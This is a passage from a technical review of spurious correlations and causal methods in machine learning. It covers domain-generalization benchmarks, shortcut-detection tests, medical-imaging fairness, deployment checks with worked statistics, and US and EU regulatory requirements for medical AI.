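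Delzer and Bender found this problem throughout their experiments. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. Group DRO was steadier, probably because it had only one setting to tune, which left fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on validation by luck.

Selecting RR-ClArC models by validation score failed on Follicles when the researchers replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which parts of them influenced the model. With the true labels, the top-ranked model was also the best on the test data, though models with similar validation scores had quite different test scores. With the SpRAy labels, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, and the researchers called choosing by them "basically as arbitrary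 as choosing a model at random". The chosen model's mean group accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 72.5% without any correction.

Follicles had more than two validation images per group, so the small sample alone does not explain this failure. SpRAy mislabeled more than a third of the images in one of the groups it identified, and it produced no usable labels on CelebA Blond. For methods that need group labels, a few hundred careful human annotations may therefore help more than a better training algorithm.

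In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) found that choosing models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than choosing them by ordinary validation. That approach requires confidence in the causal graph that implies the independence.

### Ordinary training on standard benchmarks

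Concern about model selection goes back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods on data from unseen sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets using nine algorithms, including ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and a version of group DRO that treats each source as a group. They gave every algorithm the same network architecture, image augmentation and number of tuning attempts.

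No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point in average accuracy. The table shows why the rule for choosing settings mattered so much for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced IRM on the coloured digits dataset.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary / IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training sources | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
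| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| Cases from the test source | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

IRM clearly beat ordinary training on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test source, which a developer would not normally have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

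The coloured-digit dataset was also the only one of the seven in which the relationship between image and label changed from source to source. In the other six, the sources differed mostly in image style, such as photographs versus cartoons. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls the first kind of change correlation shift and the second diversity shift. A method designed for correlation shift has little to correct in a dataset without it.

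Later work has not overturned DomainBed's main finding. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found no clear evidence that specialised algorithms outperform ordinary training across standard benchmarks, although the specialised algorithms were more robust to wrong labels in synthetic tests. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms learned representations that were invariant across the training sources but not on unseen ones, which may be one reason they don't outperform ordinary training.

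Some researchers do report gains for methods they developed themselves. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a method that beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets it used from Wilds, a collection of realistic distribution shifts. Most other methods only matched ordinary training. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method was about as accurate as its competitors on average but better on the worst source, a difference that DomainBed's averages would hide. The testing procedure is also in dispute. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several unseen sources and starting from networks without supervised pretraining.

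### Do causal features transfer better?

It is hard to know which features a model has learned from images. Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by using tables of recorded facts about people. They chose 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural split between the groups of people used for training and new groups.

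For every task, the features were sorted into nested sets based on published research. A "causal" feature almost certainly influences the outcome and is unlikely to be influenced by it. The "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is plausible or runs both ways. In predicting diabetes, education and past smoking are causal, while obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change their diet. High blood pressure is anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of it. The new domain in the diabetes task was a different racial group.

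The main comparison used 42,000 trained models. If causal features transfer better, models restricted to them should lose less accuracy than other models in the new domain, and perhaps be more accurate there.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
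| All features lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM and similar methods failed to beat standard models using arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

Part of the explanation is that the strict selection discards most of the features. It kept 4 of 23 for predicting income and 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. In the hospital task, the causal model lost less accuracy than the model with all the features, but only because it predicted the majority outcome for every patient, regardless of their data.

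Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object to how Nastl and Hardt classified the features. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models, and found that many "causal" features were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the supposedly non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed. They argue that a true causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the classification was wrong or there were hidden confounders.

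This objection is fair if the study is treated as a test of causal theory. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. They also checked whether misclassified features could explain the results. They removed single causal features, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. None of the resulting models beat the one that used all features, except in a task about students' answers. The exceptions there included a few of the random subsets. In that task, accuracy in the new domain rose when the model could not use the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

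These checks cannot rule out every alternative, because a task with 23 features has more than eight million possible subsets. But if researchers who consult the literature cannot identify the stable causes of income, a developer who follows the same procedure probably can't either. Algorithms for discovering causes from data did no better. PC, a widely used one, found any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and the features it selected never beat the arguably causal set.

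### Benchmarks on which the shortcut still helps

A benchmark can also make a causal method look useless if the spurious correlation changes too little to put the model that relies on it behind. Suppose the shop tests its models on new products where sentiment agrees with the label in 80% of reviews, down from 90% in training. The sentiment model's accuracy falls to 80%, but it still beats the detail model's 75%.

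The same holds for models in between. Let a model follow sentiment in a random share m of reviews and detail in the rest. If sentiment agrees with the label in a share p of the test reviews, the model's accuracy is

- in training: 0.75 + 0.15m
- in the test: 0.75 + (p − 0.75)m.

When p is above 0.75, relying more on sentiment raises both figures, so the models that do best in training also do best in the test. Below 0.75, the models that do best in training do worst in the test, so only a test in this range can reveal the harm done by the shortcut.

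Researchers use the term "accuracy on the line" when, across many models, test accuracy rises in a line with accuracy on familiar data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a distribution shift can reliably measure reliance on spurious correlations, and shows that a strong rising line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks do show such a line, so by this standard, ordinary training's success on them is weak evidence that removing spurious features is pointless.

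A rising line can also hide failures within a benchmark. Suppose 80% of the shop's test reviews come from products where sentiment is right 95% of the time, and the other 20% come from products where it is right 20% of the time. Sentiment is then right in 80% of reviews overall, so the line rises, but every increase in reliance on sentiment lowers accuracy for the second group of products.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the test data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. They found coherent subsets of this kind, some containing more than half of the test data. Because they searched specifically for such subsets, the results show that these failures exist but not how often they would occur in use.

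The pattern depends on training as well as the benchmark. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on coloured digits with some wrong labels, the rising line disappeared when networks fitted the wrong labels exactly and returned when the researchers stopped training early.

### How the guarantees and the results can both hold

The theoretical argument for causal features, as Nastl and Hardt present it, is that the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error if the new domain can change the features by any amount. This guarantee also requires that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that the mechanism producing the outcome stay the same. It does not imply that the causal predictor is the best, or even good, after a mild shift. In the anchor regression example, the purely causal weight was the worst choice when nothing changed.

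Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features won when s was still 1 in the test data, and the causal model won when s was −1. They tested only these two values, but the point where the ranking changes is easy to calculate. Suppose r is a single feature, x and r are independent with variance 1, the noise also has variance 1 and b = 1. With unlimited training data, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² with both features and 1 + s² with x alone.

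| Value of s in the new setting | Both features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Removing the non-causal feature helps only if that feature loses more than half its influence. In this formula, r contributes directly to y, so the simulation really compares a stable feature with an unstable one. That distinction also explains why anti-causal features improved Nastl and Hardt's models. A symptom doesn't cause a disease, but if the disease produces it in much the same way everywhere, a model that ignores it loses accuracy for no benefit.

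Nastl and Hardt add that if domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one domain can be the best in all. This requires cases with the same recorded features to have the same chance of each outcome in every domain. A developer should then use every feature to approximate that predictor as well as possible. Nastl and Hardt believe many ordinary tabular datasets may meet these conditions, and they ask proponents of causal methods to provide real benchmarks where the methods succeed. Their suggestions include predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

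In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and that some benchmarks did not measure performance meaningfully. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. A hospital that expects a new scanner to reverse a correlation might use the coloured digits. If it expects only a slightly older population, the tabular tasks are probably a better guide, and no causal method has yet beaten a standard model with all the features on those tasks.

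## What evidence should be required before deployment?

A benchmark can help a developer choose a method, but it does not show that a particular model is fit for use in a particular place. Ordinary validation may not either. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to detect tumours in breast MRI images, using training and validation data in which every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Two networks reached 99% accuracy in validation. On test patients for whom scanner strength was unrelated to tumours, they scored 52% and 55%, while networks trained on random splits scored 77% or more. People cannot tell images from the two types of scanner apart by eye, so looking at the images would not have exposed the problem.

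The correlation in this experiment was perfect, and how much accuracy fell depended on the feature. When ethnicity replaced scanner strength, one network's accuracy fell only from 85% in validation to 72% in the test.

The checks below are meant to catch failures that ordinary validation misses. No regulator or study prescribes the whole sequence. Some checks follow published recommendations, and others are inferences from how causal methods have failed.

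| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| A written causal graph, with its untested assumptions | The penalty suppresses a core feature or enforces the wrong independence condition |
| Proof that the original model relied on the feature | The developer corrects a problem the model does not have |
| Less reliance on new counterfactual pairs | The model has learned only to pass the edits used in training |
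| Accuracy by group | A good average hides harm to a small group |
| Reliance on other spurious features | One shortcut has replaced another |
| Results across penalty strengths and plausible graphs | Success depends on one lucky setting or one doubtful arrow |
| Data from a new site or period | The correction works only where the developer trained it |
| Monitoring, with a trigger for withdrawal | The data change after deployment |

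### The graph and the data behind it

A causal graph for a chest X-ray classifier might have arrows from age to disease, from age to the image, and from the hospital to the scanner and the mix of patients. The developer should record the evidence for each arrow and mark the assumptions that the available data cannot test, such as the absence of a hidden confounder.

The graph also affects how much reliance is acceptable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, point out that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, so a model's reliance on it should match its true causal effect, not be zero. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and that effect can differ between places and periods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues leave the decision about such proxies to whoever deploys the model. Brown,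 Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, recommend consulting subject experts, patient groups and the literature about plausible links between an attribute and the disease.

Falsification tests can reject some graphs. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) adds a two-part check on individual correlations. It studies language model agents that store notes about past tasks and reuse them. In a simulated household, agents that visited the fridge first tended to succeed. The suspected confounder was the type of task, since cooling an object requires the fridge.

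The first part of the check is statistical. If X is the early visit, Y is success and C is the confounder, the correlation that remains after adjusting for C is

r(XY given C) = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

The correlation between visiting the fridge first and succeeding fell from 0.62 to 0.03 after the adjustment. This would happen if, for example, both had a correlation of 0.78 with task type, because (0.62 − 0.78²) / (1 − 0.78²) is about 0.03.

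In the second part, an intervention, the researchers replay the tasks with the suspected confounder held fixed and compare the results with episodes in which it varies. A spurious correlation should appear only when the confounder varies. The researchers accept a correlation as spurious only if both parts support that conclusion.

Three weaknesses limit what a developer can conclude from this check:

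- The first part treats a correlation that is no longer statistically significant as if it were zero, which is easy to achieve with little data. With 50 episodes, a test at the 5% level would miss a remaining correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time.
- The researchers could replay episodes only in two simulators. For dialogues and online shopping, a language model rewrote the records, and a rewritten record cannot show what a real customer would have done.
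- If nobody recorded the confounder, the researchers hold a measured proxy fixed, which may leave some confounding in place.

### Whether the original model relied on the feature

*UNMASK* automatically tests which correlated features a trained model uses. A language model proposes possible shortcuts as rules that a program can run, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". For the sentence pairs in MNLI, it proposed 625 rules. The pipeline removed duplicates and faulty rules, checked which of the rest predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, and kept the top ten.

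GPT-4o edited examples to remove each of ten features without changing the correct answer, and a different language model checked the edits. The pipeline counts a model as using a feature if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six, so developers need to repeat the test for each model.

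On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 features that the researchers could test. These features were words such as "excellent" and "awful", which express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. When the researchers tried to remove them from one model anyway, most methods made little difference, but LEACE lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. A developer who doesn't first check whether a model uses a feature could therefore damage a sound model by trying to remove it.

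A negative result is useful evidence only if the test had enough data to detect an effect. In MNLI, the feature most strongly associated with a label was a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second. The researchers concluded that neither model used this feature, but they had only 27 pairs, which is too few to rule it out. Removing the feature lowered BERT's predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.7 points for another feature that passed the test with 75 pairs. The researchers estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. At their stricter threshold of 0.01, an 80% chance would require about 120 pairs.

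Some features, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, are hard to edit. Brown and colleagues' test, ShorT, doesn't require editing them. It gives a network a second task, predicting age, and varies how strongly that task encourages the network to represent age or discourages it from doing so. The researchers trained 125 networks for each dataset, with five random starts at each of 25 strengths. They tested whether networks that held more information about age also had error rates that varied more with age. The table includes a similar test for race. A positive correlation means that networks with more information about the attribute tended to perform less equally across it.

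| Condition and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age: original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same task, link between age and disease strengthened | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same task, ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected results when Brown and colleagues strengthened or removed the link between age and disease. They concluded that a shortcut was present in the original X-ray data, but that a shortcut probably did not explain the unequal performance on acne. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because correlations of 0.22 and 0.18 are too close to distinguish with roughly 100 networks in each test. They also caution that the method detects a shortcut without measuring its strength, and that small subgroups can make the result misleading.

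Their data clearly show that holding information about an attribute is different from relying on it. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the balanced data and 47% in those trained on the strengthened data. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more information about age were less fair, with a correlation of 0.82 in one task. The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data. Measuring how much information a model holds about an attribute may help a developer choose between versions of the model, but it does not prove that any one version relies on the attribute.

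### Reliance after the correction

A developer who trained a model on counterfactual pairs should test it on pairs made in a different way, because the model could otherwise pass by recognising quirks of the editing process. If a language model wrote the training pairs, for example, people could write the test pairs. *UNMASK* keeps its edited examples out of training partly for this reason.

People should check the test pairs for editing errors before anyone looks at the model's predictions. A reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted and found that 94 preserved the right answer and 98 removed the feature. At that rate, the right answer would change in about 18 of 300 pairs, and a perfect model's predictions should change on those pairs too.

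Suppose the corrected model makes the same prediction for both versions in all 300 checked pairs. The true flip rate, meaning the share of pairs in which the prediction changes, may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p = 0.0099, so the developer can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
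|---|---|
| No flips in 50 pairs | 5.8% |
| No flips in 300 pairs | 1.0% |
| One flip in 300 pairs | 1.6% |
| No flips in 3,000 pairs | 0.1% |

These bounds hold only if the pairs are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle. If the 300 pairs were five edits each of 60 originals, and the model treated all five edits alike, they would count as only 60 pairs and the bound would be 4.9%. In *UNMASK*, for example, the editor produced 55 acceptable edits for the feature with 27 pairs, but many came from the same originals.

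Counting flipped predictions misses changes in confidence, so the developer should also report the average change in probability and compare it with the change that harmless paraphrases cause. Measuring the original and corrected models on the same pairs would show how much of the reliance the correction removed.

### Accuracy by group and other shortcuts

Small groups make accuracy estimates imprecise. If a model is right in 80% of n cases, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

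| Cases in the group | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% accuracy in one group and 75% in another, a developer needs to test about 1,100 cases in each. Small samples also tend to make the worst group look worse than it is. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the developer tests 50 cases per group, the lowest group score will typically be about 69% by chance. The developer should therefore choose the groups and the minimum acceptable accuracy in advance, and collect more cases for any group that scores below that minimum.

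The type of error matters too. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model wrongly declared sick patients healthy, because that mistake can delay treatment. Overall accuracy can also hide a trade-off between two types of error. *UNMASK* compared its rules with simple word lists as inputs to the same correction method, using online comments. For all eight identity groups, its rules made the model more accurate on harmless comments about the group but less accurate on toxic ones.

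A correction can also worsen calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In Yang and colleagues' tests for the label "no finding", models with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration. A hospital that uses the probabilities to set priorities would need to compare both error rates and calibration across groups.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another, so the developer should also retest every other feature on the list. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the model uses none of the features. A stricter threshold or a second test on fresh data reduces this risk.

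The list itself may be incomplete. On the online comments, *UNMASK*'s rules recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had recorded, but missed "male" and "female". Such rules also cannot describe topic or writing style. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines several kinds of shortcut test, so it relies less on any single one. It cites earlier work in which the scanner model used strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture. Staff who know how a hospital assigns patients to scanners might suggest that feature when an automatic search would not.

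### Penalty strengths and plausible graphs

A single corrected model may do well only because of one setting or one random start. Brown and colleagues' test used 25 strengths and five random starts, which is a useful way to check for this. A developer could plot reliance, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy against the penalty's strength, λ, and look for a range of values where all three are acceptable. If λ = 0.3 works but 0.2 and 0.4 fail, the success was probably luck.

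Trying the correction at many strengths also shows how it affects accuracy. In the race test, Brown and colleagues found networks that were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In the data with a strengthened link between age and disease, reducing the information about age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly lowered accuracy. The developer should set aside a final test set that is not used to choose between these models, because validation scores are unreliable when minority groups are small.

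The same approach works for doubtful arrows in the graph. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether confounding or selection links the spurious feature to the label. Confounding calls for the unconditional penalty, and selection may call for the conditional one. The developer can train a model with each penalty and run the same checks on both. If both pass, the doubtful arrow makes little difference. If only one passes, the developer may need an experiment to establish which graph is right, because a model based on the wrong graph could still do well on the available data.

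### A new site or a later period

A correction that works in the original hospital may fail in another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on a combination of five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In Boston, without correction, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. Methods such as group DRO largely closed the gaps between groups there, with little loss of accuracy.

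A network's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair in the new data. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

For example, they trained another network on X-rays from Stanford, where it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Tests on Stanford data alone would not have revealed that the move would affect women more than men.

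If no outside data are available, developers can still reduce gaps at new sites through their choice of model. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, disease and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. Choosing a model this way is only a substitute for a test at the new site, where the sample sizes above apply to each group separately. A developer with a single site can at least hold out the most recent months, instead of a random sample, so that the test includes some real change over time.

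Few medical studies go this far. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes validation at several outside sites as the exception. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, another 2026 review, notes that most studies of models combining several types of medical data report overall performance without subgroup results.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

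Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring overall performance, performance by group and clinical outcomes. Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on it, so the developer and the hospital should agree in advance on a result at which they will stop using the model.

Suppose a model was 80% accurate before deployment, and the hospital checks 200 cases a month against later diagnoses. It withdraws the model if fewer than 148 predictions (74%) are correct. If accuracy is still 80%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.6% a month, or 18% over a year. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the chance of withdrawal in the first month is about 88%. A group that supplies only 20 of the 200 cases would need a longer period or extra checks, because a ten-point fall in such a small sample could easily be due to chance.

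Correct labels often arrive late, so the shop could monitor how often sentiment and detail agree, which it can measure immediately. Under the assumptions of Stable Feature Boosting, agreement falls from 70% to 60% of reviews if sentiment's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. With 1,000 new reviews, that drop would be more than six standard errors, so the shop could detect it before any reader votes. The drop would justify an urgent check, although it would not show whether the model's accuracy had fallen.

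Systems that store information need monitoring even if nobody retrains the model. In *The Trap of Trajectory*, adding the A-Mem memory system to the language model Qwen3.6-27B raised its success rate on household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%, but also raised the rate of reasoning based on patterns with a hidden confounder from 7.3% to 61.8%. Both the benefit and the harm came from retrieving past experience. A test of the language model alone would have missed the problem, and a test with an empty memory probably would have too.

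### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the agency did not require external validation of clinical AI models. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) proposes recommendations on validation, bias and performance monitoring, including collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The draft does not bind manufacturers, and the FDA has placed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

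Federal regulations require manufacturers to report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and to report certain corrections and removals. These rules apply after harm or a recall, so they do not replace routine monitoring of accuracy.

The FDA has also made it easier to correct a model in use. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that describe future changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Such a plan could include retraining a model to remove a shortcut.

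The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

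The rules for medical AI could change again before then. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime and into its own sector's rules. A proposal on medical devices by the European Commission (2025) would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended Act already gives developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make accuracy by group easier to measure.

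The table separates official rules from researchers' recommendations and from inferences that go beyond both.

| Check | Official position | Researchers' recommendation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | None specific | Consult experts on causal links (Brown and colleagues) | List the untested assumptions |
| Original reliance | None specific | Test the model as well as the data (*UNMASK*) | Require enough pairs before clearing a feature |
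| New counterfactual pairs | None specific | Keep test edits out of training (*UNMASK*) | Make them by a different process |
| Accuracy by group | FDA draft recommends evidence by demographic group; EU will require checks of data for bias | Report subgroup results | Set group sizes and minimum accuracy in advance |
| Other spurious features | None specific | Combine several shortcut tests (*ShortKit-ML*) | Retest the whole list after each correction |
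| Penalty strengths and graphs | None specific | Vary the strength to detect shortcuts (Brown and colleagues) | Require stable results across strengths and graphs |
| New site or period | EU will require robustness in general terms | Evaluate regularly under distribution shift (Yang and colleagues) | Hold out recent months if there is only one site |
| Monitoring | EU will require it; FDA draft recommends it | Monitor each group continuously (Yang and colleagues) | Agree on a trigger for withdrawal |

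Neither the FDA's draft nor the AI Act requires a causal graph or a counterfactual test before a system can be sold. The AI Act refers to a "causal link" in its rules on serious incidents, but this is the link between an AI system and the harm, not between a feature and a label. An official reviewer could therefore accept evidence broken down by demographic group that misses a shortcut such as scanner strength, if patients of every age, sex and race were equally likely to have each kind of scan.
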